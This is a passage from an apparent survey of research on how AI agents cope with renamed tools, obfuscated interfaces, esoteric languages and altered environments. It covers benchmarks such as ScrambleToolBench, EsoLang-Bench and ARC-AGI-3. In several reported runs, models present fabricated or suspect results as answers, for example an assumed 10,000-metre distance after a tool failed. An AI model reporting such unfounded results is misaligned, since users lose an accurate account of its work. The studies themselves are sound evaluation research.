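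Some of GPT-5 mini's WebShop results didn't fit the general pattern. It handled synonyms well in AgentBench's version but fell from 36.2 to 1.25 with symbols, and it lost about two thirds of its score in AgentGym's version with either kind of new name. Gu and colleagues don't explain this. Symbols aren't a general problem for the model, since its score on AgentBench's database tasks hardly changed (59.0 with the original names and 58.7 with symbols). OpenAI doesn't disclose its training data, and WebShop has been public since 2022, so GPT-5 mini may have been trained on it too. In this comparison, "untrained" means only that Gu and colleagues know of no fine-tuning on these environments.

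Small average changes can also hide large changes in individual environments. Before fine-tuning, Gemma3-4B gained 25 points from renaming in a film-database environment and lost 15 in WebShop. The film environment has only 20 tasks, so each task is worth 5 points.

Gu and colleagues suggest that agents depend more on names when they must learn many actions from few examples. In AgentGym, the drops were large for SciWorld and ALFWorld, which have 26 and 13 actions, and small for TextCraft, which has three. But the largest drops were in AgentBench's WebShop, which has only two actions. AgentGym's WebShop has the same two actions and about eleven times as many training runs, and three of the four models fine-tuned on it lost less than 10 points. The number of examples may therefore matter more than the number of actions, although the two sets of fine-tuned models also differ in age and origin.

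### Measuring a preference for old names

The score difference shows how much an agent loses without the old names. Gu and colleagues also measured which names an agent prefers when it can use both. They listed every action under its original name and a synonym, told the agent that the two were equivalent, and counted how often it used each. They called the resulting measure Interface Reliance (IR):

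IR = exp( (1/K) Σₖ log[(oₖ + α) / (sₖ + α)] )

Here K is the number of tasks, oₖ is the number of calls in task k that use original names, sₖ is the number that use synonyms, and α is a small constant, normally 1, that prevents division by zero. An IR of 1 means no overall preference, and an IR of 3 means that the agent uses the original name about three times as often in a typical task. Agents may favour whichever name comes first in the list, so Gu and colleagues ran every test twice, reversing the order the second time, and combined the results.

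The logarithm keeps long tasks from dominating the average. Suppose an agent makes one call in the first task, using a synonym, and 20 calls in the second, all using original names. The two ratios are (0 + 1)/(1 + 1) = 0.5 and (20 + 1)/(0 + 1) = 21. Their ordinary average, 10.75, comes almost entirely from the second task. IR is their geometric mean, √(0.5 × 21), or about 3.2.

In SciWorld, IR ranged from 0.22 to 1.08 for the models without fine-tuning and from 2.65 to 7.69 for the fine-tuned ones. In AgentBench's ALFWorld, IR reached 15.5 for one AgentLM model, but there it measures a preference for the label `ACTION` over `MOVE`, not a preference for particular names of household actions.

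A model can have a high IR without being fine-tuned on the test environment. In AgentBench's operating-system tasks, GPT-3.5 had an IR of 2.72, higher than that of one of the two AgentLM models tested. One of the original names in these tasks is `bash`, the name of a very common command shell, which the synonym version replaced with `exec`. GPT-3.5 may favor the word that appeared more often in this role in its training data.

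A low IR is also ambiguous, so IR can't replace the score difference. In AgentBench's WebShop, where the AgentLM models' scores collapsed after renaming, their IRs were 1.00 and 0.93. They showed almost no preference between names when they could use both, yet failed when they could use only the new ones. Perhaps they only needed to see the old names in the instructions. Or they may have made few recognizable calls under either name, which would also bring IR close to 1 because a task with no such calls contributes a ratio of (0 + 1)/(0 + 1) = 1. The published results don't include the call counts needed to tell which explanation is right.

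Gu and colleagues tracked Qwen3-8B over eight passes through its training data, and the two measures together were more informative than either alone. On database tasks, the early passes raised the score with the original names, lowered it with the new ones and increased IR. Later passes closed part of the gap between the two scores. In SciWorld, the gap lasted throughout training. A developer who looks only at the score with the original names could easily pick a version of the model that depends heavily on names.

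### Old names with new meanings

Lv and colleagues compared surface changes with changes of behaviour in one setting, OpenAgent. Its 12 tools look up places in Beijing, their phone numbers, the distances between them and their ticket prices. All names and phone numbers in the database are artificial, so a model can't answer from memory. The table shows accuracy on 880 test questions for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct before training, after supervised fine-tuning and after reinforcement learning. Where the table gives a range, Lv and colleagues changed two or three tools, one at a time.

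| Change | Before training | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.3 | 82.3 | 91.4 |
| Parameter key | 31.8 | 81.6 | 92.4 |
| Added noise | 28.3–30.3 | 66.9–81.7 | 89.8–91.1 |
| Synonym | 24.1–30.0 | 75.5–81.6 | 87.7–91.7 |
| Random name | 21.6–23.2 | 60.2–68.4 | 79.2–91.0 |
| Familiar name, new meaning | 19.1–22.8 | 40.8–57.1 | 64.3–73.5 |
| Changed rule | 28.0–30.5 | 68.9–76.5 | 92.3–92.6 |
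| Inverted dependencies | 20.2 | 39.7 | 43.6 |

Each score covers the whole test set, including questions that don't require the changed tool, so the effect is probably larger on the questions that do require it.

Changing the parameter key did almost no harm. The effect of noise in a tool's name depended on the tool. Adding "the" to `calculate_distance_by_coords` made little difference to the fine-tuned model, but changing `get_adult_cost_by_name` to `get_1_adult_cost_by_name` lowered its score by 15 points.

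In what Lv and colleagues call a "semantic trap", a tool keeps its familiar name but gets a new meaning. In one case, they rewrote the description of `calculate_distance_by_coords` to say that it is for testing the connection and always returns the distance between Beijing and Shanghai. A new tool, `calculate_separation_via_positions`, did the real calculation. In one failed run, the model mentioned the fixed distance in its reasoning but still called the old tool and gave the result as its answer. The fine-tuned model called the old tools at least three times as often as the reinforcement-learning model.

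Changing a rule produced a similar gap between the two models. When the discount factor in a price tool's description changed from 0.5 to 0.1, the fine-tuned model's accuracy fell by 13 points, while the reinforcement-learning model's didn't fall. In one transcript, the fine-tuned model read the new rule correctly but then wrote that 18.8 divided by 0.1 is 94. The correct answer is 188, and 94 is the result of dividing by 0.2, the factor for child tickets in training.

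Inverting the dependencies between tools roughly halved both models' accuracy. In training, the tools used a place's name to find its coordinates, the coordinates to find its phone number, and the phone number to find its name. In the test, these lookups were reversed, so the name led directly to the phone number. The tool descriptions included the new order, but both models often followed the old one. Reinforcement learning had made the model less dependent on names but not much more flexible about the order of steps.

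Lv and colleagues attribute the difference between the methods to the kind of experience each provides. Fine-tuning on successful runs shows the model only tool calls that worked, while reinforcement learning lets it make mistakes and lose reward for them. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't test it separately.

The model also seems to have depended on tool names before fine-tuning. With random names, it lost 21–26% of its accuracy before any of this training and a similar 17–27% after supervised fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning reduced the loss to 13% or less. In the semantic trap, fine-tuning made the relative loss larger for two of the three tools and slightly smaller for the third. However, the original model's percentages are less informative than those of the trained models because it answered so few questions correctly.

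### Refusals and training on changed tools

Lv and colleagues also tested whether the models refuse when a task becomes impossible because a necessary tool fails and no other tool can replace it. The original model refused in 12.2% of these cases and the fine-tuned model in 0.2%. The reinforcement-learning model also refused too rarely. In one run, it acknowledged that the distance tool was unavailable but still assumed a distance of 10,000 metres and gave that as its answer.

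Training on altered data reduced both problems. Lv and colleagues replaced 30% of the fine-tuning data with three kinds of altered runs. In the first, a tool returns an unexpected message and the model corrects its course. In the second, a tool fails permanently and the model refuses. The third has reworded tool names and descriptions. They generated these runs without using the specific changes in the test. In the semantic trap for the adult-ticket tool, the fine-tuned model's relative loss of accuracy fell from 50.4% to 4.1%. Its refusal rate on impossible tasks rose from 0.2% to 99.6%.

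The improvements came largely from different parts of the data. Reworded names and descriptions alone reduced the loss in the trap to 14.9%, but the model still refused only 2.1% of the impossible tasks. Examples of refusal alone raised the refusal rate to 99.2%, but the loss in the trap was still 38.9%. An agent that copes well with new names may therefore not be cautious. A high refusal rate also does not show that the agent found its tools unfamiliar, because a modest number of training examples can produce it.

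### When the description repeats the name

How much renaming a tool hurts an agent's performance also depends on what the tool's description contains. *Live API-Bench* (Elder, Murthi and colleagues, 2025) turned questions about 11 databases into tasks for more than 2,500 working tools. It then replaced the names of the tools and their arguments with numbered labels such as `FUNC_0` and `ARG_1`, but kept the descriptions.

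The benchmark has three collections of tools. In REST-BIRD, each question needs a single call to a very specific tool. Agents completed 32–50% of these tasks with the original names, and obfuscation (replacing meaningful names with meaningless ones) lowered their performance by only about 3%. The other two, SLOT-BIRD and SEL-BIRD, require several calls to tools that filter, sort and retrieve data. Agents completed only 5–17% of these tasks with the original names, and almost none after obfuscation.

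Elder and colleagues attribute the difference to the tools' descriptions. One REST-BIRD tool has a name that begins `get_free_meal_count_ratio`, and its description reads "Get free meal count ratio for a given county". The description repeats everything useful in the name, so an agent doesn't need the name. The descriptions of the general tools are harder to interpret.

Other reasons are possible, though. A task with three calls gives an agent more chances to confuse `FUNC_3` with `FUNC_5` than a task with one. The sorting tool's description also mentions an argument called `key_name`. If that wording stayed while the argument became `ARG_2`, the description would have referred to an argument that no longer existed. And when an agent solves only about one task in ten at the start, a small added difficulty can bring its success rate close to zero. Before renaming a tool, a researcher should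 search its description for the old names and decide what to do with them.

### Readable names and remembered answers

*When Names Disappear* (2025) shows two further ways names can affect performance. Le, Pham and colleagues tested how well language models understand programs after the names in the code are changed without altering what the programs do. The models read code and did not act as agents, but the renaming resembles that in the tool experiments.

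In one task, the models summarized a program's purpose, and GPT-4o graded the summaries. On ClassEval, a set of realistic Python classes with descriptive names, GPT-4o's own score for summarizing whole classes fell from 87.3 to 58.7 without those names. Its summary of a Minesweeper game became a line-by-line account of changes to a grid, with no mention of Minesweeper. On LiveCodeBench, its score fell only from 73.4 to 70.1, because the benchmark consists of short competition programs whose original names, such as `a` and `n`, already carry little information.

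In the other task, the models had to predict a program's output, which doesn't depend on the names used in its code. Le and colleagues took 37 fairly complex programs from ClassEval and 96 from LiveCodeBench, and changed the names in the code in four ways. These are the percentages of correct first answers on LiveCodeBench.

| Names | GPT-4o | DeepSeek V3 | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 82.9 | 99.3 | 80.2 |
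| Plain placeholders, such as `var1` | 75.5 | 98.6 | 65.3 |
| Strings of look-alike characters | 68.7 | 91.8 | 56.4 |
| Terms from another field, such as medicine | 72.1 | 98.6 | 63.9 |
| Misleading names | 82.3 | 97.2 | 75.5 |

Misleading names did less harm to all three models than meaningless, look-alike strings. If the models had mainly suffered from the loss of meaning, misleading names should have done at least as much harm. Part of the drop may therefore come from difficulty keeping track of the names, since look-alike strings are easier to confuse than the ordinary words used as misleading names. Models could also confuse tools called `tool_2c9f` and `tool_2c9e`. The samples are small, and renaming didn't always hurt. On ClassEval, plain placeholders raised Llama 4 Maverick's score from 81.1 to 83.4.

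Le and colleagues also looked for signs of memorized answers. They gave the programs new inputs that should change the outputs, and counted how often a model still gave the old output. On LiveCodeBench, GPT-4o did this 13 times with the original names, 5 times with look-alike strings and twice with misleading names. Llama 4 Maverick's counts were 9, 5 and 3, while DeepSeek V3 never did it. Familiar names seem to help some models recall a particular program and its published result. Renaming can thus lower a score on a public benchmark by making the answer harder to recall, even if the model understands the program just as well.

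### Interpreting a drop, or its absence

If an agent performs worse after its tools are renamed, its performance depended on the old names. The cause may be a habit from fine-tuning, information that only the old names contained, trouble telling the new names apart, or a remembered answer. Researchers can use logs to distinguish some of these causes. For example, an agent that keeps writing `click` after a correction is following a habit, and one that calls `tool_2c9e` when it needs `tool_2c9f` has confused two names.

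Unchanged performance after renaming is easier to misread than a drop. It doesn't show that the agent can cope with an unfamiliar tool, because the tool may still be familiar. If `tool_2c9f` keeps the tool's original description, only the name of a familiar operation has changed. An agent trained on reworded tools may even be used to strange names.

Some gaps are small for reasons unrelated to names. GPT-5 mini had a gap of zero on Mind2Web, a set of web-browsing tasks in AgentBench, because it scored zero with the original names, the synonyms and the symbols.

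In the experiment on caution, an agent may look up a record equally often before calling `delete_record` and `tool_2c9f`. This could mean that unfamiliarity has no effect on its caution, or that the new name added too little unfamiliarity to have one. The success rate can't distinguish between these explanations, since an agent may complete just as many tasks while checking more or less along the way. Separate evidence that the new name affected the agent, such as more invalid calls or accidental uses of the old name, would help.

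Under PIPE's rules, an agent that slips and writes a tool's old name gets an error message, which gives it good reason to be more careful, however familiar its tools are. The experimenter should therefore count only the checks and questions that come before the first error, or have the software accept the old name without notifying the agent and record that the agent used it.

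## How do agents cope when they must learn a tool or a language by trial?

An agent that reads a renamed tool's original description has little left to discover. To see how agents learn, researchers have to remove the description too, or replace the whole language the agent acts in. The unlabelled version of the customer database removes the description, so the agent reads only `tool_2c9f(x)`.

When an agent must learn a tool or language by trial, a low score reflects both the unfamiliarity of the tool or language and the agent's having less information. But these tests still show what agents do when they can't apply their knowledge directly, and agents differ in this far more than they do on ordinary tasks.

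### A computer with meaningless commands

*ScrambleToolBench* (Toh, Majumder and colleagues, 2026) simulates a computer with 28 tools for administrative work, such as listing a directory or checking whether another machine responds. The agent gets its tasks in plain English, such as finding a corrupted log file and submitting its ID. The three commands for submitting a solution, skipping a task and ending the episode also stay readable. Everything else goes through four layers of obfuscation. For a tool that reads a file, they look roughly like this.

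| Layer | Ordinary version | Scrambled version |
|---|---|---|
| Tool name | `read_file` | `fn_3d8a`, in a shuffled list |
| Parameters | `path`, given in the schema | `arg_0`, missing from the schema |
| Output field | `content` | `out_c2b` |
| Status | "success" or "failure" | One of two random codes, new in each episode |

The error messages restore some of this information. If the agent calls `fn_3d8a` with no input, it gets a readable message that lists the expected parameters and their types. If it then supplies text, the reply may be "File not found", which is nearly enough to identify the tool. Successful replies also help, since a list of file names looks the same whatever the tool is called.

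The agent only has to work out which label belongs to which operation it already knows, and its knowledge of computers helps at every step. The invented tool `sink_record` would be harder to identify because it doesn't match any operation the agent already knows.

An episode consists of five tasks in a row, and what the agent learned in one task stays in its context for the next. The agent has 100 actions per task. Nine of the 28 tools take no input, so one call identifies each. The other 19 take two calls each, one to reveal the parameters and one to use them. Identifying the whole set therefore takes 47 calls, so an agent could do it during the first task and still have about half of that task's budget left.

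Toh and colleagues also made the environment less stable in three ways. Between tasks, they reassigned the names of seven of the 28 tools. They made 15% of valid calls return a timeout message, and these calls did not count against the agent's budget. In some tasks, one command started a countdown of ten actions, after which the environment reset and changed the values the agent had collected.

### Completion rates

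The table shows the share of 20 episodes in which an agent solved all five tasks. It lists six of the 15 models and the average across all 15.

| Model | Unscrambled | Scrambled | + new names | + timeouts | + countdown | All combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.00 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.25 |
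| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.00 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Mean of 15 models | 0.93 | 0.32 | 0.23 | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.03 |

Few models scored near the mean of 0.32 on the scrambled tools. Three completed every episode, three completed about half, and nine completed 10% or less. Claude Sonnet 5's score did not drop when Toh and colleagues scrambled the tools, or when they added reassigned names and timeouts one at a time.

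Completion is also a strict measure, because a single failed task makes the whole episode count as incomplete. With everything combined, Claude Sonnet 5 completed no episodes but solved an average of 2.85 of the five tasks.

The successful agents made up for the missing labels by taking more actions. Gemini 3.1 Pro needed about 25 actions for five tasks with the ordinary tools and 81 with the scrambled ones, and Claude Sonnet 5 went from 26 to 116. The scrambling had no visible effect on these agents' completion rates.

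Many of the others failed because they stopped trying. In the scrambled conditions, GPT-5.4 ended the episode itself every time it failed, while nearly all of Claude Sonnet 5's failures came from running out of actions. When Toh and colleagues lowered Gemini 3.1 Pro's reasoning effort, it completed only 55% of scrambled episodes and quit early in all nine that it failed. An agent's persistence therefore has a large effect on its score, and can change with the reasoning-effort setting.

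The 28 tools in ScrambleToolBench only retrieve information, so an agent risks nothing by trying them all, and giving up does not make it any safer. In a customer database, trying every tool would eventually delete a customer's record. The agents that do best in ScrambleToolBench might be the most dangerous there, unless they notice that some of the unlabelled tools could have lasting effects. Claude Sonnet 5 immediately repeated a call after a timeout in 72% of cases, which is harmless only because the tools change nothing. If the tool made payments, a second call might charge the customer twice.

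### Names that change during an episode

When Toh and colleagues reassign names between tasks, they shuffle seven names among the tools that already had them, so a name the agent has just learned may now call a different tool. An agent with good notes can recover with little effort by following the chain of changes, which Toh and colleagues call cycle tracing.

Suppose only three names now refer to different functions. In the first task, the agent learned that `fn_a` reads files, `fn_b` lists users and `fn_c` contacts another machine. It now needs to read a file.

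1. It calls `fn_a` and gets the kind of reply that comes from contacting a machine. According to its notes, that tool used to be `fn_c`.
2. It calls `fn_c` and gets a list of users, which used to come from `fn_b`.
3. It calls `fn_b` and reads the file.

This works because the scrambled output fields stay with the tool when its name changes, so the agent can recognize which tool has answered. With seven names in the cycle, finding a tool takes six extra calls. Trying the other names at random would take about 14 on average. Each task needs four tools, so the expected number of extra calls per task is

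[1 − C(21, 4) / C(28, 4)] × 6 ≈ 4.25,

where C(n, 4) is the number of ways to choose four tools out of n, and the expression in square brackets is the chance that at least one of the four has moved.

From the second task on, Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 28.7 actions per task when tool names moved and 9.8 when they didn't. Claude Sonnet 5 averaged 36.9 and 16.4. Moving the names therefore added about 19 and 21 actions per task, between four and five times the number expected from cycle tracing. Toh and colleagues report higher ratios, 5.6 and 7.5, because they count every action beyond the five that a task requires, including those used on tools the agent had never identified. By the end of the first task, both agents had successfully used only about 21 or 22 of the 28 tools.

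After the agents discovered that a name had changed, they rarely tried the next name in the chain. Gemini 3.1 Pro did so within three actions 11.0% of the time, compared with 10.8% if it had picked at random among the names it knew. For Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 14.1% and 10.6%. More reasoning effort made its searches less wasteful, but it did not follow the chain more often.

Toh and colleagues interpret this as a gap in the agents' reasoning. That seems fair, but real software updates almost never reassign names in a closed cycle, so an agent has little reason to look for one. For a study of unfamiliar conditions, the agents' continued use of outdated names may matter more. Claude Sonnet 5 made 2.3 calls per task to names that no longer did what it remembered, and 5.3 with all the complications combined. In one episode, after a search tool's name was reassigned, calls to that name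 returned empty results, but the smaller Qwen 3.6 27B kept calling it with slightly different search terms. These agents had picked up the old names only a few tasks earlier, so a habit can form without any training.

Written notes helped somewhat. When Toh and colleagues let Gemini 3.1 Pro keep notes between tasks, its completion rate with everything combined rose from 0.20 to 0.50. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 made slightly more outdated calls with notes than without, perhaps because it didn't remove old entries.

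### Opaque tools and escape rooms

*OpaqueToolsBench* (Hallinan, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026) covers two kinds of tools that an agent may have to learn by using them. Some are simple but badly documented, and others, such as search engines, are too complicated for anyone to document fully. For the simple kind, the benchmark uses functions from the Berkeley leaderboard with their names replaced and their documentation removed or cut down. For the complicated kind, agents play chess by choosing among unlabelled chess engines, or answer hard questions with unlabelled search tools that each cover a different field.

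Hallinan and colleagues also propose ToolObserver, a method for learning such tools. The agent attempts a task, a second model uses the record of the attempt to rewrite the tools' descriptions, and the agent tries again. On the leaderboard functions, this cycle usually ends after two to four rounds, and neither model has access to the correct answer. Starting with only meaningless function names, GPT-5 reached an accuracy of 0.80 with ToolObserver, compared with 0.44 with an earlier method that tests each tool separately beforehand.

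One result shows that a collapse in score doesn't necessarily mean an agent can't use its tools. With the functions' descriptions restored but their parameters left out, GPT-5 scored zero because it kept calling the functions without any input. ToolObserver raised the score to 0.86, not far from the 0.95 that GPT-5 reached with full documentation, so GPT-5 could clearly handle these functions, and the zero came from one wrong habit.

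ToolObserver helped less with complicated tools. GPT-5 had to choose among four engines, each specialized in one phase of the game. Without documentation, it chose the best engine 24% of the time, about as often as by guessing. This rose to 40% with ToolObserver and 64% with full documentation.

The tools in *AgentEscapeBench* (2026), by Guo, Li and colleagues, are easier to understand, but the agent has to discover the procedure. Each of the 270 tasks is an escape room where the agent gathers clues from a story, calls working functions such as decoders and calculators, and uses the results in later steps until it gets the final code. It can inspect the tools and objects it sees, and more of them appear as it makes progress. When a call fails, the agent can see which inputs were right. Each room has 5 to 25 tools and objects, and Guo and colleagues build it from a dependency graph, much as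 FuncBenchGen does.

Guo and colleagues tested 16 models and a group of people. People solved 98.3% of the smallest rooms and 80.0% of the largest. Claude Opus 4.6, the best model on the largest rooms, fell from 90.0% to 60.0%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 91.7% to 13.3%. Guo and colleagues conclude that models degrade once they leave familiar kinds of task, but the experiment doesn't establish this, because the large rooms are no more unfamiliar than the small ones, where most models did well. The rooms differ in the number of steps, and the researchers trace most failures to lost clues and intermediate results. Testing equally long tasks in an everyday setting would show how much of the decline is due to unfamiliarity.

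### Four unusual programming languages

Researchers can also have the agent work in a language it has rarely seen, instead of hiding what tools do. In EsoLang-Bench (Sharma and Chopra, 2026), models try to solve 80 short programming problems, such as sorting a list or finding a greatest common divisor, in languages invented mainly for amusement. Models solve nearly all of the same problems in Python or JavaScript, so most of the difficulty comes from the language.

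A follow-up, *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (Sharma, Thorat and Chopra, 2026), tested six coding agents on these problems in four of the languages. Brainfuck has only eight symbols, which move a pointer along a row of cells and change the numbers in them. A Befunge-98 program is a two-dimensional grid through which execution can travel in any of four directions. Whitespace uses only spaces, tabs and line breaks, and Shakespeare programs read like plays.

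Each agent worked through the 80 problems of a language in a fixed order, in one long session. It could write files, keep them for later problems and run its programs as often as it liked. It had up to three official submissions per problem, and a problem counted as solved only if one of them passed all six hidden tests. After a failed submission, the agent learned how many tests it had passed but not which ones. The prompts contained no solved examples. These are the percentages of problems solved.

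| Agent | Whitespace | Shakespeare | Befunge-98 | Brainfuck | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 (highest effort) | 100 | 100 | 100 | 98.8 | 99.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 | 87.5 | 80.0 | 80.0 | 86.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100 | 70.0 | 80.0 | 15.0 | 66.3 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 88.8 | 21.3 | 13.8 | 6.3 | 32.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 81.3 | 7.5 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 24.7 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 31.3 | 2.5 | 6.3 | 5.0 | 11.3 |

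The same six models all score between 73% and 80% on SWE-bench Verified, a test that uses real problems from Python projects. Kimi K2.5 scores higher than GPT-5.4 mini on that benchmark but comes last on this one.

### Making the task familiar

The strongest agents mostly wrote Python programs that generated the Brainfuck and Befunge-98 code, a technique known as metaprogramming, instead of writing the code directly. In Brainfuck, for example, a program can print the letter A by adding 1 to a cell 65 times and then printing the cell. The Python expression `"+" * 65 + "."` generates that whole program. An agent can turn this expression into a function that generates code to print any letter, write more functions for arithmetic and comparisons, and then work out the rest of its solution in Python.

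On one early problem, Claude Opus 4.6 first wrote a 1,884-character Brainfuck program by hand, which failed. It then wrote a Python program to generate the Brainfuck code, although nothing in the prompt suggested doing so. The generated code was 24,500 characters long and passed every test.

To test how much the technique mattered, Sharma and colleagues told the two best agents to write the code directly instead of writing a program to generate it. Claude Opus 4.6 then solved 27 of the 80 Brainfuck problems, down from 64, and GPT-5.4 solved 29, down from 79. The generators didn't have to be in Python. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 63 problems when it had to write them in JavaScript and 55 when it had to use Rust.

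Weaker agents didn't benefit from written advice to build a generator and reuse its parts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 still solved only 12 Brainfuck problems with that advice. When given a small library of working Python helpers, but no solutions to any problem, it solved 64, and GPT-5.4 mini went from 5 to 53. Claude Haiku 4.5 stayed near the bottom even with the library.

An agent can turn an unfamiliar task into a familiar one, so that the experimenter is no longer observing it in unfamiliar conditions. A researcher might give an agent `tool_2c9f` for a customer database but also leave it a command shell. The agent could then skip the strange tool and change the database with a few lines of ordinary SQL. If it showed no extra caution, the researcher would learn nothing about how it treats unfamiliar tools. The log therefore has to record which tool the agent used for each change.

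Banning generators, the familiar route, doesn't isolate the effect of unfamiliarity either. Writing long Brainfuck programs by hand is laborious even for people who know the language well, so the ban made the task harder as well as less familiar, and the fall from 64 to 27 reflects both changes.

GPT-5.4 solved nearly every problem in these four languages but completed only 10% of the episodes with scrambled tools. Access to familiar tools may also help explain this gap, since the agent in the language study could fall back on Python, a shell and files, while in ScrambleToolBench it had only the scrambled tools. The two studies also used different harnesses and perhaps different reasoning settings.

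The four languages also weren't completely new to any of these agents. Sharma and colleagues estimate that public code contains orders of magnitude less of them than of mainstream languages, though it does contain some. Brainfuck has circulated among programmers since the 1990s, along with tutorials and programs that translate other languages into it, so a model may have read about the winning strategy too. Sharma and colleagues can't inspect the strongest agents' training data, and they explicitly don't claim that the languages are absent from it.

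### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 removes even the task description. The non-profit ARC Prize Foundation released this collection of turn-based puzzle games in March 2026. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize, 2026) explains that the player must explore each game to learn how it works and what counts as winning. The games involve no language or specialized knowledge, and the foundation tested them on people to make sure humans can solve them all.

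When the games came out, every leading model scored below 1%, according to The Decoder, a news site about AI. By November, several models had scored above 97%. But the scores depend heavily on the harness. The foundation's standard harness passes on only the notes the model saves. Its alternative, called a provider adapter, also preserves the model's earlier reasoning and condenses long histories. The standard scores of the last three models in this table come from Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026), and their highest scores come from the foundation's list of *Results*.

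| Model | Standard harness | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

Smaller models remain far behind, including Claude Haiku 5.5 at 2.8%.

Successful players again converted the problem into a familiar form. ARC Prize reports that GPT-6 Astra described the games as logical rules and invented its own shorthand to keep track of them. The team Tufa Labs won an early prize in the foundation's competition for open-source systems. ARC Prize says the team's entry treats each game like a coding problem, which a small model solves by writing and running Python.

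The high scores show that these agents can work out rules that nobody has explained to them. It is less certain how unfamiliar the games still are to them. The games used for scoring aren't public, but 25 others are, and a developer could train a model on those or on thousands of similar ones. This kind of task was new to every model in March, but models may have been trained on it by November.

The harness can also affect an agent's score. In July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3 under the official conditions, which, The Decoder reported, discarded its reasoning after every action. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes the tripling to keeping that reasoning and condensing older material. ARC Prize replied that it avoids provider-specific settings so that it can compare models fairly.

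A harness that discards the agent's reasoning between steps does more damage in an unfamiliar environment, where the agent has more to remember. An agent that forgets what `delete_record` does can reread the name, but if it forgets what an unlabelled tool does, it has to test the tool again. In an experiment on caution, these repeated tests would look like careful checking. The experimenter should therefore let the agent keep its reasoning between steps, and count a check as caution only if the answer isn't already in the agent's context.

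## How can a file system, shell or screen be changed so that an agent's assumptions fail?

An agent can fail even when using familiar commands if the environment has changed. It may try to save its work in a directory that no longer accepts files, or search a log file whose text encoding has changed. To study such failures, researchers keep the agent's tools the same and change the files, settings, programs or screens those tools act on.

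The table lists the main possible changes. The decoy files come from *RepoMirage* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), and the web page comes from *TimeWarp* (Ishmam and Marino, 2026). The software version is made up, and the other examples come from Singh and colleagues.

| What changes | Example | What the agent wrongly assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Permission | The directory `/workspace` becomes read-only | It can save files there |
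| Decoy files | Near-copies of a source file, with altered details, sit close to the real one | The file that looks right is the one that runs |
| Command | A substitute for `nohup`, which starts programs in the background, refuses to start a server | `nohup` works as usual |
| Data format | Log files store text as UTF-16 instead of UTF-8 | A plain search for "ERROR" finds the errors |
| Setting | The archive program `tar` adds `raw/` to every file name | Files keep their names in the archive |
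| Software version | A new version of a library sorts results by date instead of by name | The first result is the first in the alphabet |
| Response rule | Git, which tracks versions of files, settles conflicting edits by reusing an old decision | Git leaves the choice to the agent |
| Screen layout | The search box moves to the bottom of the page | The search box is at the top |

Some of these changes produce no error message. In one of Singh and colleagues' tasks, the agent counts the log lines that contain ERROR, WARNING and INFO. The logs are encoded in UTF-16, which puts extra zero bytes between the letters, so an ordinary search finds nothing. In one run, GPT-5.4-mini treated the zero counts as suspect, looked at the raw bytes, decoded the files and got the right answer. GPT-5.5, the stronger model, also treated the zeros as suspect in one run, but it kept repeating the search and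 finally reported them.

The substitute `nohup` produces an error, "Operation not permitted", which gives any agent a reason to slow down. A study of caution should therefore analyse changes that produce error messages separately from those that don't.

### Three versions of one task

Singh and colleagues make such changes with an automated pipeline called AGNI (Assumption-Guided Novelty Injection). They describe a command-line task as a triple (I, E, G):

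- I is the instruction that the agent receives.
- E is the environment, usually a self-contained virtual computer with its own files and programs.
- G is the grader, a set of scripts that check whether the agent has done the task.

A successful run in the original environment, E, relies on assumptions that the instruction doesn't guarantee. AGNI picks one of these assumptions and changes E into an environment, E′, where it is false. The instruction and the standard of success stay the same. In a third, disclosed version, a new instruction, I_disc, tells the agent what has changed but not how to deal with it.

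| Version | Task | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Base | (I, E, G) | P_base |
| Novel | (I, E′, G) | P_novel |
| Disclosed | (I_disc, E′, G) | P_disc |

Three measures follow from these success rates:

adaptation gap = P_base − P_novel

disclosure gain = P_disc − P_novel

recovery fraction = disclosure gain / adaptation gap

Suppose an agent solves 80% of the base tasks, 50% of the novel ones and 71% of the disclosed ones. Its adaptation gap is 30 points, its disclosure gain is 21 points and its recovery fraction is 0.7. Telling the agent about the changes in advance recovers 70% of the loss, and the other 30% remains even when it knows what changed.

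### From a successful run to a read-only directory

Singh and colleagues illustrate the idea with a directory, `/workspace`, that becomes read-only. Suppose the task is to summarize some data and save the result there. AGNI would work as follows, with GPT-5.5 doing every step that needs a language model.

1. GPT-5.5 attempts the base task eight times. AGNI keeps the task only if at least one attempt succeeds.
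2. GPT-5.5 reads these attempts and a reference solution, which is a set of commands known to work, and lists what they took for granted. One item on the list is that `/workspace` is writable.
3. GPT-5.5 decides which of four aspects of the environment to change: what the agent observes, how it can act, what it is allowed to do, or how the environment responds. A read-only directory limits what the agent is allowed to do. For each suitable aspect, GPT-5.5 proposes five changes, and AGNI drops duplicates and unpromising proposals.
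4. GPT-5.5 writes the changed environment and an adapted solution, which restores write access before saving the file.
5. AGNI runs both solutions in the changed environment. The adapted solution has to succeed and the original one has to fail.
6. GPT-5.5 attempts the changed task eight times without knowing about the change, and at least one attempt has to succeed.
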